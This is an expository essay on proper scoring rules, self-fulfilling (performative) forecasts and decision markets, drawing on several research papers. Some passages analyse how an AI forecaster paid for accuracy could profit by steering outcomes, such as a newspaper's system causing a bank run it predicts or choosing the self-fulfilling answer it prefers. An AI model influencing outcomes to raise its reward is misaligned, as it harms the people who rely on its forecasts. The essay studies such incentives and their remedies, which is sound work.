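| Forecasters | Ordinary market | Least possible with alignment | Aligned quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
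| 1 | $500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $500 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $500 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $500 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The firm can reach the figures in the third column with a crude rule. It offers each employee an even $500 bet that the launch will be on time, which she may accept or decline. Whichever she chooses, she gains nothing from a delay. An employee who always accepts loses $500 when she knows the launch will be late, and one who always declines misses out on $500 when she knows it will be on time, so the rule provides the required incentive.

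But for $5,000 the firm learns only which employees think an on-time launch is more likely than not. It could add a tiny quadratic reward to make them report exact probabilities, though they would then have little reason to get those probabilities right. The $20,000 in the last column pays for a meaningful penalty on every error.

### Paying people who add nothing

When all ten employees are certain that the launch will be on time, nine of them tell the firm nothing new. In the market, those nine leave the forecast unchanged and earn nothing, but under an aligned rule each must earn at least $500.

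The firm can't avoid this by refusing to pay for forecasts that repeat earlier ones. Suppose nine employees have forecast an on-time launch, and the tenth can find out whether they are wrong. The firm wants her to check and to report any problem she finds, so it has to pay her more for an accurate report than for a thoughtless one. In the market, she would be rewarded for bad news if the launch were late, which would give her a reason to make it late. An aligned rule has to pay her at least as much when the launch is on time, even though she then only confirms what the others said.

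Oesterheld and Conitzer also find, for experts who advise on a decision, that a mechanism that rewards honest reports must generally give positive expected pay even to an expert whose evidence turns out to be worthless. They suggest setting each expert's pay in advance according to how valuable her information is likely to be, and paying nothing to those whose information has no value. The firm could likewise ask only the three employees who know most about the launch. This would save $14,000 under the aligned quadratic rule, but the firm would hear nothing from the other seven, one of whom may have spotted the problem.

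### What the cheaper market risks

The ordinary market costs at most $500, not counting any harm the traders do. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have a private hint about how things stand. They trade once each, Alice first, and then each casts a "vote", which can represent doing or not doing their part of a project. The outcome is the average of the two votes. Bob may not turn up to trade, in which case he votes according to his hint.

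When Bob is unlikely to trade, the price after Alice's trade equals the outcome she expects, so people watching the market can still learn from it. When he is likely enough to trade, they collude without communicating. Under the quadratic rule, with the price starting at 50%, Alice moves it to 25% or 75%. Bob then moves it the rest of the way to 0% or 100%, and both vote to make that forecast come true. Alice takes three-quarters of the profit and leaves Bob a quarter, which is just enough to stop him from voting against her. Bob's private hint does not affect his trade or his vote.

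On the scale of the launch example, Alice would collect $375 and Bob $125. The firm would pay the most its market can cost for a perfectly accurate forecast of a result that two employees had arranged. The market's payments would not favour a successful launch over a failed one.

An aligned rule for ten employees costs at most $19,500 more than the market. If a delay would cost the firm $1 million, the extra expense is worth paying when the market would raise the chance of a delay by at least about two percentage points. If a delay would cost $50,000, the market would have to raise that chance by 39 points.

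### How far the worst case can be avoided

The firm pays the full $20,000 only when all ten employees are certain of success, which is also when it is about to get what it wanted. If they all put the chance of success at 70%, the firm expects to pay $9,800. If they are all sure the launch will be late, it pays nothing, while the ordinary market would still cost it $500. In this respect the aligned rule resembles a share of the profits. A firm with a million dollars at stake in the launch could easily pay ten people $2,000 each out of the proceeds, but it would be harder to pay forecasters this way for predicting events that bring the principal no income.

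The worst case also assumes that sabotage takes no effort and carries no risk. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a single forecaster gains at most $20 for each percentage point by which she lowers the chance of an on-time launch. If she values the effort or risk at $20 or more per point, the firm needs no bonus. In a market she can gain up to $40 per point, because the previous forecast may have been 100%. The firm also needs no further bonus for an employee who already stands to lose $4,000 from a failed launch, through her career or an existing bonus. Di and colleagues rely on preferences of this kind to keep forecasters honest in an ordinary market. They contrast that market with the mechanism of Shi and colleagues, which scores forecasters in sequence without a market and needs a subsidy that grows linearly with their number.

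A third assumption is that the firm can't charge people for taking part. Suppose the firm and the employee agree that the launch has an even chance of being on time, and that she is about to learn for certain whether it will be. Her average payment under the aligned rule is $1,000, so the firm could charge her $1,000 beforehand. She would end up $1,000 ahead or behind, and her forecast would cost the firm nothing on average.

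An employee who already suspects a delay will refuse to pay the fee, and she is the one the firm most needs to hear from. The firm could make the fee compulsory by cutting everyone's salary by $1,000 and adding the forecasting scheme. It would then have to find employees willing to bear the risk, including that of owing $2,000 after a confident but wrong forecast. To ensure that nobody ever owes it money, the firm must add $2,000 to every payment under the aligned quadratic rule, which brings the worst-case total for ten people to $40,000.

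The firm could also split a fixed budget among several employees. If ten employees share the $2,000 that one would have received, the total cost stays the same, but each has a tenth of the incentive. Calling the supplier is then worth $12.50 to each of them instead of $125, so perhaps nobody will call.

In a different setting, dividing a fixed budget among more people has an advantage. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a city that asks experts about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. The experts can't affect the weather, but some of them gain from construction and others lose by it, so they may shade their forecasts. When the city bases its spending on the average forecast, the distortion of its decision is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

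(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n)

Here γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ measures how strongly spending responds to the forecasts, and n is the number of experts. If the city doubles the number of experts on the same budget, the distortion halves because each expert has less influence on the average.

The formula holds the total of outside interests fixed. If every new expert brings an interest as large as the others', γ grows as fast as n and the benefit of adding experts disappears. Wüthrich and colleagues also point out that each expert has less reason to work at her forecast when more of them share the budget, and that recruiting experts may cost money. In the firm, a single employee may also be able to delay the launch alone, and adding colleagues does not reduce her ability to do so.

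### Workers who forecast their own finishing times

Many firms ask for forecasts from the people who control the result. A programmer, for example, says how long a task will take and then does it. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) look for a scoring system for this case. In their model, a worker tells a manager what she knows about the task, the manager predicts the finishing time x̂, and the worker then finishes at time x′. She can't finish faster than her best effort allows, but she can work slowly or pretend that a finished task isn't finished.

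They want a system in which the worker shares what she knows and works as fast as she can, the manager reports the average time he expects, and the two have nothing to gain by colluding.

An obvious pair of scores gives the worker 2x̂ − x′, which rewards her for finishing early, and penalizes the manager by the square of his error. This fails because the worker wants a long prediction, so she keeps good news to herself. The two can also agree on a long prediction that she then meets exactly by working slowly, which raises her score and leaves him with no penalty.

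The remedy is to pay both of them by a proper scoring rule for the average, tilted so that the worker's score, and the sum of the two scores, never rise with the finishing time. This is the on-time bonus again, applied to days instead of probabilities. Bacon and colleagues note that one could derive their main theorem from a generalised form of Shi and colleagues' result by giving the principal a suitable utility function. For a task that can take at most ten days, one rule from their family is

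100 − 20x′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂²

Both the worker and the manager receive this score, which comes to the following for a task that takes six days at best effort.

| Prediction | Finished in 6 days | Finished in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 16 | 8 |
| 7 days | 15 | 9 |

If the manager has predicted seven days, the worker could make the forecast come true by wasting a day, but she would score 9. She would score 15 by finishing early, even though that would make the forecast wrong.

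An honest pair who expect the task to take μ days on average expect a score of (10 − μ)². This curve has the same shape as 2p², starting at zero for the worst result and rising towards the best. The expected score depends only on the average, so the pair can't gain by slowing down to make the finishing time more predictable. But this also means the company can't reward the pair for reporting how uncertain the date is, just as the firm with three kinds of launch could learn only the expected value.

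The way a worker divides up her tasks creates another problem. If scores can't be negative, each prediction earns some points, so a worker does best to split a job into separately scored pieces, even when finishing one piece teaches her nothing about the next. The company then pays more for no extra information. If scores can be negative, she may prefer to drag out a task, because losing two points over ten hours is better than losing one point in the first hour and then more on the next nine tasks. Bacon and colleagues allow negative scores on the pieces and add a bonus for completing the whole task, large enough to cover the worst score an honest worker could receive.

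Their work grew out of a system at IBM. Since 2009, managers of the company's internal software projects had recorded their prediction for each task and the actual completion time on a "Blue Sheet". IBM calculated scores for workers and managers from these sheets and recognized the top scorers. The system met none of the four requirements. Much of the data was self-reported, which made firm conclusions difficult, but Bacon and colleagues saw some evidence that workers and managers were colluding.

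## Forecasts that change the outcome by being read

Even if the employee lets no deadlines slip, she can change the launch date by handing in her forecast. If she gives an on-time launch a low chance, the managers may send more engineers. If she gives it a high chance, suppliers may feel encouraged and deliver early. Researchers call such a forecast performative, meaning that making or reading it changes the probability of what it predicts. The firm can keep her away from the product, but it cannot stop this influence without ignoring her forecast.

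Economists once doubted that a public forecast could be right, since people would react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem from topology to show that if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast stays accurate after everyone has reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines the separate question of whether a forecaster paid for accuracy would choose to report one.

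In the model, a report r leads to true probabilities f(r). The forecaster knows f, but the principal doesn't. The Lipschitz constant L limits how sensitive the outcome is to the report. If the forecaster moves her report by 10 points, the true probability moves by at most 10L points. A fixed point is a report with f(r) = r. If L is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point.

Their main example is a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance of a run is

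f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Below are the expected payments for some possible reports under the quadratic rule scaled to $1,000.

| Reported chance of a run | True chance once people have read it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | $838 |
| 10% | 10% | $820 |
| 60% | 60% | $520 |
| 90% | 90% | $820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | $892 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The rule gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, although the first leaves the bank standing and the second probably ruins it. The 60% forecast scores much lower. Because G is convex, a fixed point between two others can never have the highest expected score of the three, whichever strictly proper rule the newspaper uses.

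The system's reward is highest when it announces that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, so the report is not a fixed point.

The newspaper could add a bonus for the bank's survival, so that G becomes 2(1 − r)². The system would then steer away from the panic, but it would report a chance of about 2% when the true chance was about 8%.

### Why honesty is almost never the best-paid report

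The launch is a simpler case, with only one fixed point. Suppose a confident forecast encourages suppliers, so that every 10 points the employee adds to her forecast raise the chance of an on-time launch by 2.5 points. L is then 0.25. If the fixed point is 70%, the true chance is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which her forecast exceeds 70%.

An employee who reports 70% earns $800 more from an on-time launch than from a late one. If she reports 71% instead, the true chance of an on-time launch rises by a quarter of a point, which is worth about $2 to her. Her forecast is now wrong by three-quarters of a point, which costs her about 11 cents. So she keeps raising her forecast until it reaches 80%. The true chance is then 72.5%, and she expects to earn $590 instead of the $580 she would expect from the honest forecast.

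*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares a forecaster who can influence the outcome to a trader. Being paid by a proper scoring rule is equivalent to buying shares that pay out if the event happens, at steadily rising prices, until the price reaches her estimate of the event's probability. By then she owns many shares. If buying one more at a small loss makes the event more likely, the shares she already owns gain value, so she buys it.

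In symbols, when she raises her report slightly, her expected payment changes at the rate

G″(r)·(f(r) − r) + f′(r)·G′(r)

The first term is the effect on accuracy, which is zero at a fixed point. The second is the report's influence multiplied by her stake. At a fixed point, this second term is zero only if the report has no influence or the curve G is level. A strictly proper rule's curve is level at one point at most. For the quadratic rule, that point is 50%. The firm could tilt the curve to be level at 70% instead, but it would have to know the answer before asking for the forecast.

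Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For a function f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability one the highest-scoring report is not a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The next table keeps the fixed point at 70% and varies the influence.

| Influence L | Best-paid report | True chance | Error | Expected payment |
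|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | $580 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 points | $581 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 points | $590 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 points | $640 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 points | $850 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | $1,000 |

The error grows with her influence at first and then shrinks, because a forecaster with a lot of influence can make an exaggerated forecast nearly true. At L = 1 every forecast comes true, so she forecasts an outcome with certainty and is perfectly accurate. A firm that judged her only on accuracy would trust her most when she had the most control over the launch.

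When L is close to 1, a forecaster can profit from misreporting even if there is only one fixed point and it is harmless. In one of the paper's constructions, the only fixed point is 80%, but if the forecaster reports a lower number, the true probability falls by almost as much. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports 0% lowers the true probability to 2.4% and expects to earn $952, compared with $680 for honestly reporting 80%.

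The distortion reverses when reactions to a forecast push the outcome in the opposite direction. If the managers respond to each 10-point cut in her forecast by sending enough engineers to raise the chance by 2.5 points, she reports about 67% when the true chance is about 71%.

The bonus that keeps her from sabotaging the launch also makes her forecasts less accurate. Under the principal-aligned rule G(p) = 2p², her stake at 70% is $2,800 instead of $800. In the example where her forecast encourages suppliers, she would report 100% when the true chance was 77.5%. The firm might welcome the extra 7.5 points, but it couldn't rely on her forecast for planning.

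### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the distance between the best-paid report and the true probabilities is at most

L × L_G / γ

L_G is the steepest slope of G, so it measures the largest stake the rule gives the forecaster. γ is the smallest curvature of G, so it measures how heavily the rule penalises inaccuracy where it is most lenient. If the firm doubles every payment, both double and the bound stays the same, because it depends only on the shape of G.

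The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes. With two outcomes, an error of 10 percentage points is a distance of 0.14. For the quadratic rule with n outcomes, the bound is L·√((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71L for two outcomes and 0.89L for five. At L = 0.25, a two-outcome forecast can therefore be off by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The logarithmic rule does better. Its slope has no limit, but the bound also holds when the slope and curvature are compared at the forecaster's actual report. The logarithmic curve bends more sharply as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which gives a bound for two outcomes of 0.316L, or about 5.6 points at L = 0.25. In numerical tests with straight-line reactions, the worst errors under both rules reached these bounds for every L up to 0.5.

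### Exponential rules and their price

The firm can reduce the error by choosing a curve whose slope is small everywhere in comparison with its curvature. An exponential has this property. If r is the reported chance of an on-time launch, let

G(r) = (2/K)·e^(Kr)

The ratio of slope to curvature is then the same at every report, and it shrinks as K grows. The error is at most √2·L/K, so the firm can make it as small as it likes by increasing K. The curve never falls, so the rule is also principal-aligned if the firm wants outcome 1.

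But the penalty for a misreport of a given size now grows exponentially with the probability. To reach an error of ε, Oesterheld and colleagues choose K so that a small misreport is penalized e^(L/(6√2ε)) times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. For ε = 0.01, this factor is about 360 at L = 0.5 and about 130,000 at L = 1.

Even these figures are too low, because the paper's bound guarantees only an error of at most 2ε for that choice of K. To guarantee ε, the firm has to double K, which squares the factor.

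| Influence L | Factor as published, ε = 0.01 | Factor that guarantees ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 130,000 | 17 billion |

With the published factor at L = 0.5, if a small misreport near 50% costs the employee one cent, the same misreport near 67% costs her $3.60. A misreport that costs a cent near 0% would cost over $22 trillion near 100%. If the firm scales the rule down to payments it can afford, she has practically no reason to care about accuracy over most of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues expect an AI system trained on such a rule to be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3.

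Could a cleverer curve avoid this? They prove that none can. Take any proper rule that keeps the error below ε for every f with sensitivity L, and compare what it costs the forecaster to misreport by 4ε/(L + 1) at different true probabilities. Over a range of width d that stays a little away from 0 and 1, the largest of these costs exceeds the smallest by a factor of at least

L/(2L + 6) × [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)d/(8ε) − 5/2)

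This is exponential in 1/ε for a given L, and exponential in L for a given ε.

At moderate accuracy, the theorem requires a much smaller factor than the exponential rule's. Between 25% and 75%, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the required factor is only about 7, and at L = 0.5 the theorem requires nothing. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the required factor is above 10²⁰. So a firm that can accept errors of about a percentage point might find a curve with a much smaller factor than the exponential's, but a firm that wants errors ten times smaller cannot.

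When there are several fixed points, the exponential rule also still gives the forecaster an incentive to prefer one over the others, because the forecaster scores highest near the one with the highest r. If r is the chance of a run, the newspaper's system would cause the run and forecast it accurately.

### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the firm can't get a fully accurate forecast, however much it pays. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any L above zero, a three-outcome forecast has a minimum error that no proper scoring rule can remove. As L becomes small, this minimum shrinks no faster than in proportion to L.

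With two outcomes, a report can be wrong only by being too high or too low, which moves it up or down the curve. With three, the possible forecasts fill a triangle and G is a bowl above it. A report can then also be wrong sideways, along a contour of constant height. The forecaster's expected payment is the height, at the true probabilities, of the plane that touches the bowl at her report. That plane is level in the direction of the contour, so a small sideways error barely lowers her expected payment. If people react to sideways errors in a way that pushes the true probabilities uphill, she gains from making them. A steeper bowl increases both her gain and her penalty, and every bowl has a stretch of contour straight enough for this to work.

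The firm that distinguishes sound, late and faulty launches is in this position. The proof gives a minimum error of about 0.013L for small L, while the quadratic rule's bound for three outcomes is 0.82L. Much better rules than the quadratic may therefore exist, but no rule is exact.

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes each to see how large the errors typically are. For each world, they computed the highest-scoring report under the quadratic rule. The true probabilities were a mixture of five randomly drawn lists of probabilities, with the reported probabilities as weights. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

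| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from report to true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A distance of 0.1 results when the forecaster overstates one outcome by 7 percentage points and understates another by 7. On average, the errors were 0.40 below the theoretical bound. They correlated more strongly with how far the fixed point was from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41) than with how strongly the world reacted (0.31). This is as expected, because the forecaster has more at stake when the fixed point is farther from even.

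Real reactions are unlikely to look like random mixtures, and a single forecast usually has much less influence than these did. The earlier post concedes the same about single yes-or-no predictions, but adds that influence may build up when a system makes many.

Adding more forecasters can help with this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a market model in which the price settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on it, because no trader can then change the outcome much by moving the price. Some ways of training an AI system also settle on fixed points, because they adjust the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as given.

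### Auditing the forecaster

Another approach is to check the forecast and fine the forecaster if it was false. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to two models of influence. In the "drift" model, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as with the encouraged suppliers. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay home. The forecaster's expected fine grows with the size of the misreport.

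Chan proves that adding audits to a strictly proper rule never fully removes the incentive to misreport in either model, however large the fine, except when the original probability is exactly 0, 50% or 100%. As before, for small misreports the expected fine grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from influence grows in proportion to it, so the gain from a small enough misreport exceeds the expected fine.

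For the drift model and the quadratic rule there is an exact formula. If p is the original probability and k is the severity of the audits, the forecaster reports

r = p + L(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4L)

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the launch example, with payments scaled to $1,000, an expected fine of $90 for a 10-point exaggeration corresponds to k = 9. It brings her report down from 80% to 71%. A fine of $990 brings it to 70.1%. In practice that is a good result, and it avoids the lopsided stakes of the exponential rule.

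Chan proposes removing the remaining distortion by paying the forecaster a flat salary and relying on the audits alone. The forecaster then has no stake in the outcome and minimises her expected fine by telling the truth.

Either way, the auditor has to know or discover the true probability. A subpoena might reveal an analyst's private estimate. But if the auditor could work out the probability alone, the firm would hardly need the analyst. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm. A salaried forecaster also has no reason to learn more than she needs to pass the audit.

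### Forecasting each possible reaction separately

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%. The old theorem doesn't apply, because the policymakers' reaction jumps at 50% instead of varying smoothly.

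The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both are correct whatever the policymakers do. In general, the forecaster can condition on whatever the forecast affects the outcome through, which here is the decision about distancing. Similarly, the firm could ask for the chance of an on-time launch with two extra engineers and the chance without them.

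This works only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a gloomy forecast also demoralises the team, the chance with two extra engineers still depends on what the forecast was. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which things influence which, a correct forecast is certain to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route. The principal therefore has to know what the routes are and observe what happened on each. Boeken and colleagues admit that this requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

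Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not report it. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can predict a terrible jam on Route A, so that everyone takes Route B, and then score well on its forecast for Route B. Because nobody takes Route A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

Boeken and colleagues extend this to an impossibility theorem, which says that unless more is known about how people choose between the conditions, no ordinary scoring rule with varying payments guarantees correct forecasts, even for the condition that occurs. Their proof uses a perverse reaction to the forecast. Suppose one way of organising the launch has a 50% chance of success, for which an honest forecaster expects $500 under the quadratic rule, and another has a 90% chance. If the managers choose the second way only when she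 puts its chance at 85%, she will say 85% and expect $815. No real manager behaves quite like this, but a principal who wants a guarantee has to rule out such reactions, which requires knowing something about the decision rule.

One fix is to divide each score by the probability that the forecast's condition would occur, so that rarely tested forecasts count for more when they are tested. The principal must know that probability, and every condition must have some chance of occurring. A principal can meet both requirements by choosing between actions at random.

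### Paying for accuracy without paying for predictability

The quadratic rule rewards the employee both for matching the true probability and for that probability being close to 0 or 1. Her gain from influence comes entirely from the second reward. A reader of the Alignment Forum post asked whether a rule could give an honest forecaster the same expected score at every probability, and guessed that such a rule might have to score forecasts in batches.

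Boeken and colleagues construct such a payment by charging the forecaster for the divergence between her report and the true probability. For the quadratic rule, the charge is 2(r − f(r))². It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so she will report a fixed point if one exists. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's system would pay nothing for a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%.

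The principal doesn't know f(r), but can estimate it from repeated outcomes. If y is the share of n outcomes in which the event happened, then

(y − r)² − y(1 − y)/(n − 1)

is on average equal to the squared error (f(r) − r)². The subtracted term corrects for luck. It requires at least two outcomes for every condition that occurs, because a single outcome can't separate a bad forecast from an unlucky one.

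Suppose the firm launches two similar products under a single forecast of 70%, and each has the same independent chance of being on time. The charges below are on the scale of the quadratic rule.

| Result | Charge to the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Both on time | $180 |
| One on time, one late | −$420 |
| Both late | $980 |

If the true chance is 70%, these average out to zero. If it is 90%, she loses $80 on average, the same as she would lose under the ordinary quadratic rule for that error. She gains nothing by making the launches more predictable, so the firm can pay her a salary and deduct the charges.

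She still has a reason to do research. If she doesn't know whether the shared chance is 95% or 45%, her best report is 70%, with an expected charge of $125. Finding out with a phone call would save her that $125, the same as under the ordinary rule. Forcing both launches to be on time would also save her $125, because she would then know the chance, though this is much less than the $420 she could gain from interfering under the ordinary rule. Only a forecaster who already knows the true probability has nothing to gain from changing it.

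The method suits forecasts that cover many similar cases, such as loan defaults or hospital readmissions. It can't score a forecast of one election, one war or one product launch.

### Answering with a range

When every fixed point earns the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one the forecaster reports. Heitzig regards this choice as the real danger. A capable system that is free to choose among several self-fulfilling answers could learn to choose the one it prefers. Influence itself is not a fault, since people consult a forecaster because they want the answer to influence them.

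Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. The rule starts with the probability of the outcome if the system gave no answer. It adds the probability if people read that value, then the probabilities if they read any selection of the values collected so far, and repeats this last step until it produces no new values. The result is the smallest set that stays correct however its readers narrow it down.

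For a simple yes-or-no question, under a mild assumption about how people react, the system reports a range. One end is the probability without a forecast, and the other is the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly asking for a single number and reacting to it. If the chance of a bank run would be 30% without a forecast, the system reports 10% to 30%. If it would be 70%, the system reports 70% to 90%. A variant that has to include every fixed point would report a range at least as wide as 10% to 90%, from which depositors would learn very little.

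This makes the forecast less precise, but it doesn't cost the principal money. The system also needs an estimate of how people would react to every answer it might give, including the ones it never gives. Heitzig notes that set-valued forecasts are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule, so a principal can't easily obtain such ranges by paying for them.

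## Decision markets and the cost of random choices

A firm usually asks for a forecast because it has a decision to make. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use forecasts to choose an action. The firm opens one market for each action it might take, to forecast what will happen if it takes that action. When trading ends, the firm compares the prices and picks an action. It later settles the market for that action and calls off every bet in the others. *Policy Markets* gives the example of bets on war that are called off if Clinton is not elected president. The price of these bets estimates the chance of war under Clinton.

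Open Philanthropy (2014) describes two uses Hanson had in mind. An aid organisation could fund the projects whose markets predict the largest fall in deaths, and a company could compare forecasts of its share price with and without its chief executive. According to *Hail Jeffrey Wernick*, a post on Hanson's blog, Wernick founded and ran two firms using prediction markets from 1981 onwards. At one of them, bets settled almost every decision, including all hiring after the first few employees.

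The firm takes only one action, so it can check only the forecasts for that action. As in the earlier example of the two traffic routes, a false forecast about one action can lead the firm to choose another, which leaves the false forecast untested.

### One expert and two suppliers

Suppose the firm can keep its current supplier, which gives a 70% chance of an on-time launch, or switch to a new one, which gives 10%. The firm follows the max rule, taking the action with the highest forecast chance of success. It pays one employee by the quadratic rule, scaled to $1,000, for her forecast about the supplier it chooses.

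| Her forecast for the current supplier | Her forecast for the new supplier | Supplier the firm chooses | Her expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 10% (honest) | Current | $580 |
| 0% (false) | 10% (honest) | New | $820 |

She earns $240 more by steering the firm to the worse supplier, because a launch that will almost certainly be late is easier to predict. Her forecast for the new supplier is accurate, and nobody learns that her forecast for the other supplier was false.

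Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. The quadratic rule fails because it is symmetric, so it rewards a correct prediction of failure as much as a correct prediction of success. Chen and Kash extend their analysis to other decision rules. The quadratic rule would suit a principal in one of their examples, who takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50%.

For the max rule, Othman and Sandholm use an asymmetric version that pays 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. Its expected-score curve, p², rises all the way from 0% to 100%. Doubling it gives the principal-aligned rule G(p) = 2p² from the launch example. The employee now expects $980 if the firm keeps the current supplier and at most $20 if it switches. Whichever supplier she steers the firm towards, she can't expect to earn more than the height of the curve at that supplier's true chance, and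 the curve is highest for the best supplier.

This guarantees an honest forecast only for the action the firm takes. The employee could put the new supplier's chance at 10% or 60% and earn the same, as long as the current supplier stays ahead. Othman and Sandholm proved that a principal who chooses without randomizing can't guarantee honest forecasts for the other actions, since those forecasts never affect the payment.

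### Why the asymmetric rule fails in a market

In a market, a trader earns money only by improving the forecast for the action the firm ends up taking. An example adapted from Othman and Sandholm shows why this is a problem. The market's forecast is an 80% chance of an on-time launch with the current supplier and a 30% chance with the new one. The last trader agrees about the current supplier but believes the new one's chance is 75%.

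If she corrects the second forecast to 75%, the firm keeps the current supplier and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 81%, the firm switches, and under the rule G(p) = 2p² she expects to earn $398. A later trader who shares her beliefs has no reason to correct the 81%. The firm would go back to the current supplier, whose forecast is already right, so the trader would earn nothing.

The same manipulation works under every strictly proper scoring rule. When two actions are nearly equally good, a trader can change the decision by exaggerating only slightly. She loses almost nothing by doing so, and her reward for correcting a large error can be substantial.

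The firm can also lose much more than five percentage points. If the last trader knows that the new supplier's chance is 10% when the market says 50%, she can honestly report 10% and falsely claim that the current supplier has no chance. The firm then switches to the new supplier and calls off her bet on the current one, and she expects to earn $320 for her correction.

As a partial remedy, Chen and Kash discuss paying a trader for her own forecast alone, without subtracting the previous forecast's score. This gives her the same incentives as a single expert, but the firm's cost grows with the number of traders it pays this way. They suggest making the offer only occasionally, to a trader picked at random.

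### Dividing the score by the probability

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's estimate of the chance of a profit is 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 33%. If she reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also falsely reports that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and her expected payoff under the quadratic rule is $222.

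Their remedy is the earlier fix for rarely tested forecasts. The principal gives every action some chance of being taken and divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If dₐ is the probability of action a, rₐ the report about it and pₐ the expert's belief, her expected score is

Σ dₐ × (1/dₐ) × S(rₐ, pₐ) = Σ S(rₐ, pₐ)

The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same score as if the principal had tried every action and paid her for each forecast. She therefore gains nothing by changing the decision. The probabilities also cancel in market payments, which are differences between such scores.

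Here is the energy example again, with the company taking the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time.

| Expert's report | Expected payment, original market | Expected payment, random choice and scaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Solar 33%, wind 40% (honest) | $0 | $222 |
| Solar 33%, wind 0% (false) | $222 | −$98 |

The honest expert now gets paid for her knowledge of solar even though the company will probably choose wind. Lying about wind would cost her $320 on average, because the company might invest in wind anyway and would then multiply her loss by 100.

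Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. They have reason to work on every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more when they are.

They also prove that a market needs both the random choice and the scaling. If an action has no chance of being taken, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both experts, but it can be honest for at most one of them.

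The scaling follows from a second requirement, that no trader should gain by shifting the probabilities of the actions. If a trader becomes slightly more optimistic about one action, her expected payment changes in proportion to the probability of that action times the difference between her payments after success and after failure. This product has to stay the same whatever the probability is, so when the probability halves, the difference must double. Only the part of the payment that depends on the outcome needs scaling.

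Random choice without the right scaling can make a market's forecasts less accurate. Chen and Kash give a rule that is strictly proper for one expert when the principal picks each of two actions in proportion to its forecast chance of success. Suppose a market uses this rule and already shows the correct chances, 80% and 70%. A trader who knows they are correct does best by changing both to 75%. The principal then can't tell from the forecasts which action is better, and later traders who share her beliefs will leave them unchanged.

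The scaled scores can also be used to train software agents. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) did this in simulations where each agent held part of the information needed for a choice.

### What random choices cost

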